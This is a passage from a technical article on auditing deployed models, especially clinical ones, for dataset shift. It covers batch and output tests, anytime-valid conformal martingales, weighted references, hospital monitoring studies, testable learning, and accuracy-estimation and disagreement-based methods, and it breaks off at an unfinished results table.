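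The second difference is that an auditor may have to answer for individual cases. If a patient was harmed, the auditor learns little about that patient from finding that the month's patients were typical as a group. Suppose 10 records in a batch of 1,000 are completely unlike the training data. They can change the KS gap by at most 0.01, well below the threshold of 0.061 for two samples of 1,000 records, so the auditor cannot rely on the batch test to detect them.

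The benchmark on aerial photographs scores the two kinds of method separately for this reason. A domain classifier comes closest to combining them, because it ranks records by how different they look from the training data. But like Data-SUITE's, this ranking needs a threshold before any record counts as out-of-distribution.

The third difference is independence from the model. Engineers want to know whether their model is working properly, so it makes sense for them to use it in the test, but an auditor has reasons to avoid relying on the system being audited.

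### Testing the model's own outputs

The most successful method in *Failing Loudly* is a borderline case of input checking, because it tests an image classifier's output probabilities. An auditor runs the same classifier on the reference sample and the new batch, then compares the two sets of probabilities using one KS test per class. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

If this test finds a real difference in the model's outputs, the distribution of inputs must have changed, because a fixed model always gives the same output for the same input. The test is in effect an input check that uses the model's output as a short summary of each record. This summary works well because a classifier keeps the information that separates the classes and discards much of the rest. If the proportions of the classes change, the proportions of its predictions will too, provided it can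 tell the classes apart.

Matching outputs do not show that the inputs match, because many different inputs can produce the same output. Suppose a model predicts illness from a blood test and ignores age. If the new patients are 20 years older but have the same blood results, the output test will not detect the difference. In the extreme case, if a model gave everyone the same risk, every batch would pass. The problem was milder in the mammography experiments described earlier, where comparing outputs missed most changes of scanner.

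Whether that is a fault depends on what the auditor wants to find out. DataEval offers a related test, which compares the model's uncertainty about the new records with its uncertainty about the reference records. According to its documentation, the test has the advantage of ignoring changes that don't affect the model's certainty, such as different lighting, but it misses records that the model gets wrong with confidence. Those may be the ones an auditor most needs to find, because nobody is likely to double-check a confident prediction.

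The auditor also needs the provider to give them access to the model. An update between two batches can change the outputs even when the inputs have stayed the same, so the auditor should run both samples through one recorded version. Access to only the model's final decisions is much less useful than access to its probabilities. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the predicted class, detection with 100 images fell from 47% to 22%.

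If the reference sample has labels, an auditor can train a separate classifier on it, which keeps most of the benefit and makes the test independent of the provider. *Failing Loudly* used a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves, so its results support this option as much as they support using a deployed model. The auditor should still test the inputs directly, because even an independent classifier ignores whatever did not help it predict the labels.

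## Repeating the check on a live stream

A deployed model keeps receiving records, so an auditor has to keep checking them, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a clinic tests a new batch each week at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the 52 tests are independent and the patients never change, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

A Bonferroni correction for the 52 tests would lower the threshold for each one to about 0.1%. In the blood-test example, a batch of 100 patients would then need 67 high results instead of 61 to raise an alarm. If the true share rose from 50% to 60%, the chance of detecting the change in any one week would fall from 46% to 9%, and the average wait for an alarm would grow from about two weeks to eleven.

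The stricter test also ignores earlier weeks' results. Ten weeks with 58 high results each would raise no alarm, although 580 out of 1,000 has a p-value below one in a million. Recalculating the p-value on the running total each week doesn't work either. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who continuously checks a p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. The paper is about auditing outputs, but the same problem applies to inputs.

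The auditor needs an anytime-valid test, meaning one whose limit on false alarms holds however often the auditor looks.

### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is a test of this kind. It measures evidence by the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the records are not exchangeable. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, build one in four steps:

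1. Give each record a score. An input audit can use the distance to the nearest training record, which needs no labels.
2. Put held-out reference records first and the deployment inputs after them. Convert each score to a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of scores so far that are lower.
3. Before seeing each p-value, choose whether to bet that it will be high (ε = 1), bet that it will be low (ε = −1), or not bet (ε = 0).
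4. Multiply the gambler's capital, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

The exact formula in the second step is

p = (number of lower scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n

where n counts all the records so far, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The new record counts as equal to itself. If it is the hundredth record and 94 of the others have lower scores, p is between 0.94 and 0.95.

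In this invented example, new patients tend to be further from the training records than the reference patients were, and the gambler always bets on high p-values.

| Patient | p-value | Capital multiplied by | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 3.27 |

Six more patients with p-values of 0.9 would take the capital past 20, which is the alarm level for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the records are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The multiplier then averages 1, so the game is fair, and no way of choosing the bets can make the gambler richer on average. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value is its present value.)

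The chance of ever reaching 20 in a fair game that starts at 1 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler could stop at 20 and come out ahead on average. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds for as long as the monitor runs, so the auditor can check the monitor after each patient.

The reference records have to come before the live ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that a martingale does not grow if a harmful shift is present from the first record, because all the records are then exchangeable with each other. The paper also finds that only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that came early in deployment and lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

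The order of the new records matters too. If a clinic sees its older patients in the morning, the records aren't exchangeable, so the check can raise an alarm even though the population is the same every day. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding records in randomly shuffled batches to avoid such alarms.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wine, with white wines as the reference data and red wines as the new data. They set the alarm level at 100, for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. In 1,000 simulations, the distance score, which uses the inputs, raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Scores based on errors in predicting the wine's quality took between 55 and 720. The inputs gave the fastest warning, but red and white wines are easy to tell apart. A fast warning is also not always useful since, as Vovk and colleagues note, a model that still predicts well on different inputs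 does not need retraining.

### Changes that come late

The gambler usually loses money while patients are ordinary, and one who always bets on high p-values typically has about 0.01 left after 100 of them. The average stays at 1 only because of rare, very lucky runs. If every p-value after those 100 patients is 0.9, an alarm takes 23 more patients, compared with 9 if the high p-values had started with the first patient. After 1,000 ordinary patients, it takes 144.

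Vovk and colleagues reduce the losses by splitting the capital between the three bets and redistributing 1% of it after each record. Their gambler still typically loses about 0.4% of the capital on an ordinary record. Another remedy is the CUSUM procedure, which dates from 1954 and raises an alarm when the capital reaches c times its lowest earlier value. Old losses then don't matter, and the time of the lowest value gives a rough estimate of when the change happened.

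But CUSUM has a weaker guarantee. It will eventually raise a false alarm, and the guarantee is only that the average wait for one is at least c records. For a clinic with 100 patients a week and c = 10,000, that is at least 100 weeks. This may suit an engineer who can restart the monitor, but an auditor who has to defend every alarm may prefer the stronger limit.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the stronger limit and still detect late changes quickly. In effect, they divide the starting capital among many gamblers. A new gambler starts betting at each record, having kept their share in cash until then, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. In a test on photographs with 1,000 reference images, the corrupted images began after 8,000 clean ones. The new method raised an alarm after a median of 51 corrupted images, compared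 with 245 for an earlier method. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with this guarantee can avoid that.

### A growing or a fixed reference

In the martingale described above, each new record joins the group that the auditor compares later records with. After a change, the new kind of patient therefore gradually stops looking unusual. Once 1,000 changed patients have followed 1,000 reference patients, they make up half the comparison group. In one of the wine experiments, the capital stopped growing after about 900 red wines.

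A fixed reference sample avoids this but makes the p-values dependent on each other. Suppose the reference patients happen to be a little younger than the population they came from. The auditor compares every new patient with that same sample, so a gambler who bets on high ages keeps winning even though the patient population hasn't changed.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, correct the odds. Nine reference patients, sorted by age, leave ten slots into which a new patient can fall. The first new patient has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in each slot. If that patient is older than all nine, the chance that the next one will be too is 2 in 11, because the first result suggests that the reference sample is short of old people. In general, with n reference records, the chance that record t falls in slot j is

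(1 + number of earlier new records in slot j) / (n + t)

Betting against these odds is a fair game, and the false-alarm limit is exact. The correction also weakens the evidence over time. If the change was present from the first monitored record and n is 1,000, the thousandth new record gives about half as strong a signal as the first. Kuang and Xia prove that any given reference size limits the power of every test that makes no assumptions about the distribution.

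Liu and colleagues instead tax each of the gambler's bets to cover possible error in the reference sample. With 1,000 reference records and 95% confidence in the sample, a standard formula gives a tax of 4.3 percentage points, so betting on high values becomes profitable only when the average p-value exceeds 0.543. The 5% limit holds only if the reference sample is not unusually bad. Allowing for an unusually bad sample raises the overall limit to 9.75%.

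Some monitors skip the correction. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee is unproven when the reference is frozen, so it relies on false-alarm rates measured over the periods tested. An auditor using such a monitor should also rely on measured false-alarm rates, and record how long the test ran.

These methods can detect only changes that affect both the score and the bet. If a new machine makes readings more variable without changing their average, high and low p-values both become more common, and a gambler who bets on just one of them gains nothing. Kuang and Xia therefore put half the capital on a second bet, that p-values will move towards or away from the extremes. Splitting the capital gives up at most half the winnings of the better bet.

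### Allowing for expected change

Sometimes the clinic knows that its patients will change. Suppose it opens a unit for people whose blood tests are usually high, and expects the share of high results to rise from 50% to 80%. The auditor can weight each reference patient with a high result by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each of the others by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted reference sample then has 80% high results, and a test against it raises an alarm only if the patients differ from what the clinic expected.

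In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) build this idea into a martingale that learns the weights as records arrive. In an experiment on medical spending data, they changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 test records. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one didn't.

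The weighted martingale in WATCH uses prediction errors, so it needs labels. A second martingale uses only inputs. If only the input martingale rises, the shift is probably mild enough for the weights to correct. If both rise, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for the weights to correct. If only the weighted one rises, the likely cause is concept shift.

Weights that adapt automatically are risky in an input audit, because they may adjust to changes that the monitor should flag. The auditor should first ask the clinic to state what change it expects. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) describes a test for this case, in which the weights are fixed before monitoring begins. The test uses only the inputs to check whether the weighted distribution is close enough to the real one. However, weighting can't make up for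 patients missing from the reference sample. If nobody in the sample is over 90, no weights will show what data from a ward of 95-year-olds should look like.

### Windows, seasons and slow drift

Many hospitals use simpler monitors that run a batch test on a moving window of recent records, such as the last 30 days. A long window gives the test more power but makes it slower to detect a change. Five days after a sudden change, only a sixth of the records in a 30-day window come from after the change.

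Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, measured the effect of sample size by replacing a growing share of a batch of chest X-rays with images of men. With 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 5% once they had replaced 40% of the batch. With 500 images it never fell below 10%, even when they replaced half. A clinic that takes 50 X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

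Overlapping windows also produce related results. If the auditor tests the last 14 days every morning, each window shares 13 days with the one before, so a single odd weekend can keep the alarm on for two weeks. The auditor should count that as one alarm.

Seasonal change can cause alarms every year. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have a cough in winter and 10% in summer, and the training sample covers a full year and averages 20%. A January batch of 400 patients would almost always fail a test against the whole sample, although the model was trained on many winter patients. Comparing the batch with only the January records in the training sample solves this. If the training sample contains only summer patients, the January alarm is correct, and the auditor should not adjust for the season.

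The choice between a fixed and a moving reference matters most for slow drift. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients a month, and the share with high blood test results rises by one percentage point each month from 50%. If the auditor uses a moving reference, comparing each month with the one before, the chance of an alarm each month is about 7%, hardly more than the 5% expected with no drift. Against a fixed reference of 1,000 patients, the chance reaches 98% by the ninth month. With the moving reference, the share could reach 74% in two years while alarms remained only slightly more frequent than if nothing had changed.

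A moving reference is still useful for finding sudden faults, such as a broken sensor, and it gives fewer alarms about known changes. But it only compares new inputs with recent ones. To check whether new inputs still match the training sample, the auditor needs a fixed reference, which should change only when the provider retrains the model.

### What monitors found in hospitals

Kore and colleagues tested their monitor on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto. They replayed past records, comparing 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two periods. The monitor combined a compressed version of each image with a classifier's predictions for 14 conditions.

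The check flagged the arrival of Covid-19 and then the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The second alarm shows the effect of a moving reference, since inputs at the end of a wave differ from those of the month before but may well be moving back towards the training data. The p-values were not corrected for repeated testing.

The classifier's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave, so someone watching only that figure would have missed the new disease. The stable AUC was not evidence that the classifier was safe to use, because Covid-19 was not among its 14 conditions and the AUC did not measure whether it recognised the disease. Simulated shifts also affected performance on single conditions more than they affected the averages.

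The monitor detected increases in some groups more easily than in others. It detected extra patients aged 18 to 35 when they replaced 5% of a batch, but detected extra patients over 65 only when they replaced 30%. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because patients over 65 already made up 62% of patients. Replacing 30% of the batch with them therefore raised their share by only 11 percentage points, while the 5% replacement raised young adults' share from 6% to almost 11%. Even so, a hospital can't assume that its monitor protects every group equally.

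The Toronto study of seven hospitals also used past records. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic with earlier data, but their 14-day windows flagged April 2020, during the first wave, because averaging over a long period can hide a short change. Changes in how often one hospital ordered blood tests coincided with a fall of 0.12 in AUC for patients with respiratory diseases.

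The monitor's failure to flag the new troponin test is harder to judge because the monitor compared only the model's predictions. A test on the troponin column might have detected the upgrade, and a note from the laboratory would certainly have revealed it.

Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital were the first to notice a problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They reported getting too many alerts, so the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

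Dataset shift is one possible cause. But more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been correct even though there were more than the staff could handle. An input check could probably have shown within days that the patients were unusual, but not whether the alerts were wrong. Counting the alerts would have revealed the nurses' problem sooner.

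Most of this evidence comes from replaying old data, where researchers know when the change happened. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions only a few reports of monitoring in actual operation. Little is known so far about how often hospital staff act on such alarms or whether patients benefit.

### Should monitoring be standard?

Dolin and colleagues argue that it should be, at least for predictive models in health care. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. Their evidence includes the figure mentioned earlier, that only 9% of registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan, though a hospital may monitor a tool without one. They propose testing first for a shift, then for worse performance, and then identifying the affected patients.

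*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from radiology societies, asks for less, saying that institutions "could elect to" record what the inputs look like when they accept a model and re-evaluate the model if the inputs change.

Repeating the check costs money because somebody has to collect the data and investigate the alarms. Kore and colleagues argue that it can also save money if a hospital pays experts to label new records only after an alarm. That works for covariate shift, but concept shift may never set off an alarm, so the hospital should still label a small sample at regular intervals.

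Alarm fatigue is a more serious problem. A hospital with 20 models and a weekly test on each at the 5% level can expect 52 false alarms a year. With anytime-valid tests at the same level, it can expect at most one of the 20 models ever to raise a false alarm. But these tests don't prevent correct alarms about harmless changes, and staff may learn to ignore those too. The hospital can reduce the number of such alarms by setting a tolerance, and it can send alarms to a data team before nurses and doctors.

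Labels are also scarce, which Dolin and colleagues list among the open problems. Their second stage needs correct answers, so a hospital without labels can complete only the first stage and then has little to guide its decision. This is a good reason to budget for labels. Checking inputs is still worthwhile without them, because it may be the only early warning available.

### After an alarm

The evidence that the hospital gathers after an alarm should decide what it does next.

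| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The live software processes a record differently from the training software | Repair the pipeline and rerun the affected records |
| Only some records, or one group, are unlike the training data | Withhold those predictions or refer the cases to a person |
| The inputs have changed but the model is as accurate as before | Keep the model and record the reason |
| The model is less accurate and enough new labelled data exist | Retrain, then test before release |
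| Errors could cause serious harm and no quick remedy exists | Withdraw the model |

The auditor should look for a pipeline fault first, because that takes little work and needs no labels. If a sudden change affects one column at one site, a new form or machine is a more likely cause than new patients. Retraining before ruling out a fault can fit the model to faulty data, and the model will then do worse once someone fixes the fault.

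While the investigation continues, the hospital can withhold predictions for the records that a record-level check flags. This works only if the problem is confined to those records. The hospital also needs enough staff to review the cases referred to them. If 300 of 1,000 daily cases look unusual and staff can review only 50, the hospital has to restrict the model's use instead.

To choose between keeping and retraining the model, the hospital needs labels from the current population. Suppose the model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital regularly labels a sample of 90 men and 10 women to match its patients. The measured error is 11%. If the share of women later rises to 90%, the true error rises to 19%, but the old sampling plan will still give 11%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to show that a hospital can use an input alarm to learn that it should change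 which records it labels.

In the Toronto study, updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and training on the previous 60 days worked best. Longer training periods led the model to overfit or forget what it had learned earlier. Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the old model would have scored at most 0.56, but in their other tests the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main disease groups.

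To choose data for retraining, Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the newest records and keeping data up to the point where it detects a change. However the data are chosen, retraining has to wait for new labels. A model that predicts death within two weeks can't be retrained on today's patients for at least two weeks, so retraining doesn't help in the first days of an emergency.

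Withdrawing a model is right when its likely errors do more harm than working without it. To judge this, the hospital should measure how well staff do without the model before releasing it. For the Michigan sepsis alerts, the nurses' reports showed that the alerts were a real burden, and research had not shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes, so the hospital could reasonably pause the alerts without first proving that the inputs had shifted.

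## When a difference in inputs means worse predictions

After an input alarm, a hospital wants to know whether its model has become less accurate. The hospital can't tell from the inputs alone, because the model could be right about every patient in a batch or wrong about every one, whether the batch looks normal or strange.

### Two clinics with the same inputs

Suppose a model calls a patient ill whenever a blood test is high. In the training sample, half the patients had a high result, and exactly those patients were ill. Two clinics adopt the model, and half the patients at each have a high result. At the north clinic, the same rule holds, so the model is right about everyone. At the south clinic, a different disease lowers the blood marker, so the patients with normal results are the ones who are ill, and the model is always wrong.

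An input audit receives the same data from both clinics. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it passes the north clinic 95% of the time, so it passes the south clinic just as often. More records or a better test would not help. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turn this argument into a theorem about every method that has labels for the training data but none for the new data. They call the example contrived, since the training data contain almost no information about the new population. But the argument also applies to milder cases, such as the concept shift described earlier.

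A test can also raise an alarm when the model's predictions are no worse. Suppose the north clinic moves to another town and all its patients have new postcodes. The total variation distance between the old and new inputs is 1, the largest possible, so any reasonable test that includes postcodes will raise an alarm. But if the model doesn't use postcodes and the disease is the same in both towns, the model's predictions are as good as before.

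Even if an auditor can examine the model, leaving out the columns it ignores is risky, because a column can affect the right answer without affecting the model's answer. Suppose the blood marker rises less in older patients and the model ignores age. If patients are now older than those in the training data, more of the ill ones will have normal results and the model will miss them. An auditor who dropped the age column would lose the clearest warning of this.

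If the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, the model's error rate can't rise by more than the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. A distance of 0.03, for example, allows at most three extra errors per 100 patients. To use this limit, you need a maximum for the distance, but a domain classifier gives only a minimum. Klivans and colleagues note that even simple distribution-testing problems can require a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of columns.

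Anyone who wants to predict harm from a shift therefore has to add information, assumptions or both.

| Approach | What it uses besides the inputs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model that can refuse new data | Training labels | One model of a chosen type does well on both old and new data |
| Estimate accuracy from the model's confidence | The model and labelled test data | Confidence means the same on the new data, or the auditor can correct for the difference |
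| Look for disagreement among plausible models | A model built for this purpose | The correct answer for each input has not changed |
| Combine a few new labels with predicted ones | Some true labels in every round | The labelled records are a random sample of the new ones |
| Re-create the change on old labelled data | The model and records of pipeline faults | The records cover the important faults, and the remaining inputs reflect how the population changed |

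### Learning with the option to refuse

In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects the new data or accepts them and produces a model. Klivans and colleagues require two properties, each of which may fail with a small probability δ:

- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the model has low error on the new population.
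- Completeness: if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Without the completeness requirement, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by rejecting everything. If the inputs differ in a way that doesn't affect the type of model the algorithm is learning, the definition lets it either accept or reject them. An ordinary two-sample test doesn't distinguish these harmless differences from harmful ones.

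The guarantee covers the model the algorithm produces, not one that a hospital already uses. An auditor could still use the guarantee indirectly. Suppose the algorithm's model is wrong for at most 2% of new patients, and the hospital's model disagrees with it on 10% of them. If both models only answer yes or no, the hospital's model must be wrong for 8% to 12% of them. The auditor can calculate this range without any new labels, provided the guarantee's assumptions hold.

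#### Matching moments

One of the algorithms compares moments, which are averages of columns and of columns multiplied together. In the earlier example of high blood pressure and excess weight, the two conditions went from always occurring together to never occurring together. If each condition counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the average of each column stays at 0.5, but the average of the product of the two columns falls from 0.5 to 0, so a test of moments would detect the change.

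The algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose a degree k, which limits how complicated the model can be.
2. Calculate the moments of the new inputs that involve up to 2k factors. Reject if any of them is too far from its value under the training distribution.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the training labels, and answer yes wherever it is positive.

The second step works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial. For example, the difference between x and 2x − 1 is 1 − x, and its square is

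1 − 2x + x²

The average squared difference depends only on the averages of x and x². If those are 0 and 1, it is 2, whatever else is true of the data. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data will therefore nearly agree on any new data with the same moments.

The correct labelling rule is usually not a polynomial, so Klivans and colleagues bound it between two polynomials. For every possible input, one is at or below the rule and the other is at or above it, and the average gap between them is small on the training distribution. If the moments of the new inputs match those of the training data, the gap stays small on the new inputs and the fitted polynomial stays close to the lower one. The fitted polynomial must then be close to the correct rule too.

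Comparing moments takes less work than measuring the full distance between two distributions, but the number of moments still grows quickly as more factors are allowed in each. A dataset with 100 columns has about 5,000 moments with up to two factors and about 4.6 million with up to four.

#### The error that no algorithm can remove

The south clinic shows that soundness can't promise low error in every case. Klivans and colleagues therefore let the promised error depend on

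λ = min over f of [error of f on the training distribution + error of f on the new distribution]

where f ranges over all models of the chosen type. If one model is perfect on both populations, λ is 0. For the south clinic, λ is 1, because any answer that is right in training is wrong there. The auditor can't calculate λ without labels for the new data.

They prove that any such algorithm's error guarantee must grow in proportion to λ. For the moment-matching algorithm, they prove a bound of 32λ + ε, where ε is an error the user chooses. This bound is weak for most real tasks. If there is no shift and the best possible model is wrong 1% of the time, λ is 2% and the bound is at least 64%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but an auditor can't certify that.

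The table shows how running time grows with the number of columns, d. A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each column's value by a weight, adds the products and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. The O notation leaves out constants, so the formulas don't give times in seconds.

| Type of model | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace with a threshold of zero | Log-concave (a family that includes the normal distribution) | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
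| Halfspace with any threshold, if λ = 0 | Normal | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Halfspace with any threshold | Normal, or random yes-no values | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Several halfspaces (ℓ) that must all answer yes | Normal, or random yes-no values | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision tree of size s | Random yes-no values | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

Reducing ε from 10% to 1% doubles log 1/ε but multiplies 1/ε² by 100, so the second row of the table is a large improvement on the third. Klivans and colleagues achieve this by treating two cases separately. If the training sample contains both yes and no answers, they estimate the halfspace very precisely, then check that few new inputs fall where similar halfspaces would disagree. If nearly all the training answers are the same, they use a few moments of the new inputs to check that those inputs are not too spread out, then predict that answer for every new input.

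For some types of model, the certificate requires an impractical number of records. One type is the monotone rule, in which changing an input from no to yes can never change the answer from yes to no. If the permitted error is 10% or less and there are enough columns, every algorithm that gives the certificate needs at least 2^(0.04d) training records or at least that many new records, where d is the number of columns. For 1,000 columns, the formula gives about a trillion. The same limit applies to rules whose answer is yes inside a convex region. Learning either type is much faster without a shift, so the certificate accounts for the difference.

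#### Neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the method to models that predict a number, including neural networks. They measure error by the square root of the average squared error. If the algorithm accepts, the error on the new population is at most

opt + λ + ε

where opt is the lowest training error that any network of the chosen type can reach. There is no factor of 32 here. With no shift, λ is twice opt, so the promise is about three times the best possible error.

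Listing all the moments would take too long for these networks, so the algorithm builds a smaller set of features from the training and deployment inputs together. It then takes fresh records from each, compares how the features vary individually and together, and rejects if the difference is too large.

| Network, with bounded inputs | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer with sigmoid (S-shaped) units | Polynomial in d, M and 1/ε |
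| A single ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^O(1/ε) |
| Depth t, units whose output never changes faster than their input | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^Õ(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε) |

M is a limit on the size of the labels, and k is the number of units in the first hidden layer. The last row covers most common networks, but the time is prohibitive. With 100 units, a depth of 2 and ε = 0.1, the expression in the exponent is already 20,000.

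The method assumes that extreme values are rare in the training inputs and that the labels, including the new ones, are not too extreme, but it assumes nothing about the new inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some assumption about the new labels is necessary, because a few patients with enormous labels could otherwise make the average error very large without any sign in the inputs.

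### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A hospital that already has a model needs a way to check that model, and *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for classifiers. The method estimates the model's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data and compares that estimate with its accuracy on labelled test data.

The provider needs a labelled holdout set, separate from the training and test data. The filter then works as follows:

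1. For each holdout record, calculate 12 signals from the model's output, such as its highest class probability and the gap between its top two classes.
2. Fit a logistic regression that uses these signals to predict whether the model is right.
3. Apply the regression to the test data and the user's data. The average predicted probability of being right is the estimated accuracy.
4. Test whether the estimated accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than a chosen margin.

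The null hypothesis is that accuracy has dropped by more than the margin, so the user has to provide evidence that the model is good enough. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive". As with the equivalence test described earlier, a model can't pass if there are too few records.

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on 1,000 test records and 88.5% on 1,000 user records, and the margin is three percentage points. If the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 in both sets, the p-value is 4.7% and the result is "suitable" at the 5% level. With only 200 user records, the p-value is about 17% and the result is "inconclusive".

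#### When confidence is misleading

The estimate is only as good as the logistic regression, which learned from the provider's data. A model may stay confident on new data while making more mistakes. Pouget and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a small labelled sample from the user. The corrected margin is

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

where m is the original margin and each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the real one. Suppose the labelled sample shows that the model is really right for 80% of the user's records instead of 88.5%, and that the estimate for the test data is correct. Then the new margin is 3 − 8.5 = −5.5 points. The user's estimated accuracy would have to be at least 95.5% for the real one to be within three points of the test accuracy, so the model fails.

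This correction uses the labels that the filter was supposed to make unnecessary. Without the correction, or some other way to know the calibration error, there is no limit on how often the filter can wrongly approve a model. Pouget and colleagues did not use the correction in their main experiments because such labels are often unavailable.

#### Results on real shifts

They tested the filter on three datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. FMoW contains satellite images to sort by land use, RxRx1 contains images of cells with different genetic changes, and CivilComments contains online comments that may be toxic. The margin was zero, so any loss of accuracy made a model unsuitable.

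| Dataset and user data | Correct decisions | Unsuitable cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, same distribution | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| FMoW, shifted | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| RxRx1, same distribution | 100% | 0% |
| RxRx1, shifted | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| CivilComments, same distribution | 93.3% | 0.2% |

The 91.9% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly three-quarters of the shifted FMoW cases were unsuitable. A filter that rejected every case would have been right almost 75% of the time.

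When the model's accuracy on the FMoW user data was more than three points below its test accuracy, the filter never approved it in about 8,400 experiments. But those experiments reused 46 groups of user images and three trained models, so they amount to far fewer than 8,400 independent trials. When the model was three to six points more accurate on the user's data than on the test data, the filter did not approve it in up to 20% of cases.

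Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift, not for label shift or concept shift. It also checks average accuracy, so a model can pass while doing badly for a small group.

### Disagreement among plausible models

As defined in the discussion of conformance constraints, a record is unsafe if models that fit the training data disagree about it. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to batches with a method called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

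D3M has three stages:

1. **Train.** Fit a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each record instead of a single one. The deployed model uses the average.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw a random batch of held-out records and generate many sets of plausible answers for it. Find the set that disagrees most with the deployed model, and record the share of records on which they differ. Repeat this for many batches.
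3. **Deploy.** Do the same for a batch of new records, and raise an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high compared with the held-out batches.

Suppose the highest disagreement is 14% or less in 95% of the held-out batches. A new batch with 22% would set off an alarm at the 5% level. The calculation needs no new labels, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data after calibration.

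#### What an alarm means

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the correct answer for each input stays the same. If the deployed model then gets worse, some model that fits the training data must disagree with it more often than before. The correct labelling rule is one such model, as long as it belongs to the type of model they consider.

Disagreement among plausible models about new inputs doesn't prove that the deployed model is performing worse, because it may still happen to be right. According to the paper, disagreement would prove this if its rate rose by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and ε is the permitted training error. But the rate of disagreement is the probability of an event, so it can't rise by more than κ, and the condition never holds when there is a shift. An alarm shows that the training data don't determine the right answers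 for the new records, which is a good reason to collect labels, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are wrong.

D3M can also miss harm. If some plausible models already disagree strongly with the deployed one on ordinary records, new disagreement on other records may not raise the maximum disagreement. In that case, the theory doesn't guarantee that D3M detects the harm much more often than it raises false alarms. Training a more accurate model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives then fit the training data equally well.

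#### How often D3M detected worse performance

The researchers used heart disease records from different hospitals, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, and Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals. Performance was worse on all the new data, so a good monitor should always raise an alarm. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 10%. The table also includes Detectron, an earlier method that trains new models to disagree each time it checks a batch.

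| Data | New records | D3M | Detectron | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
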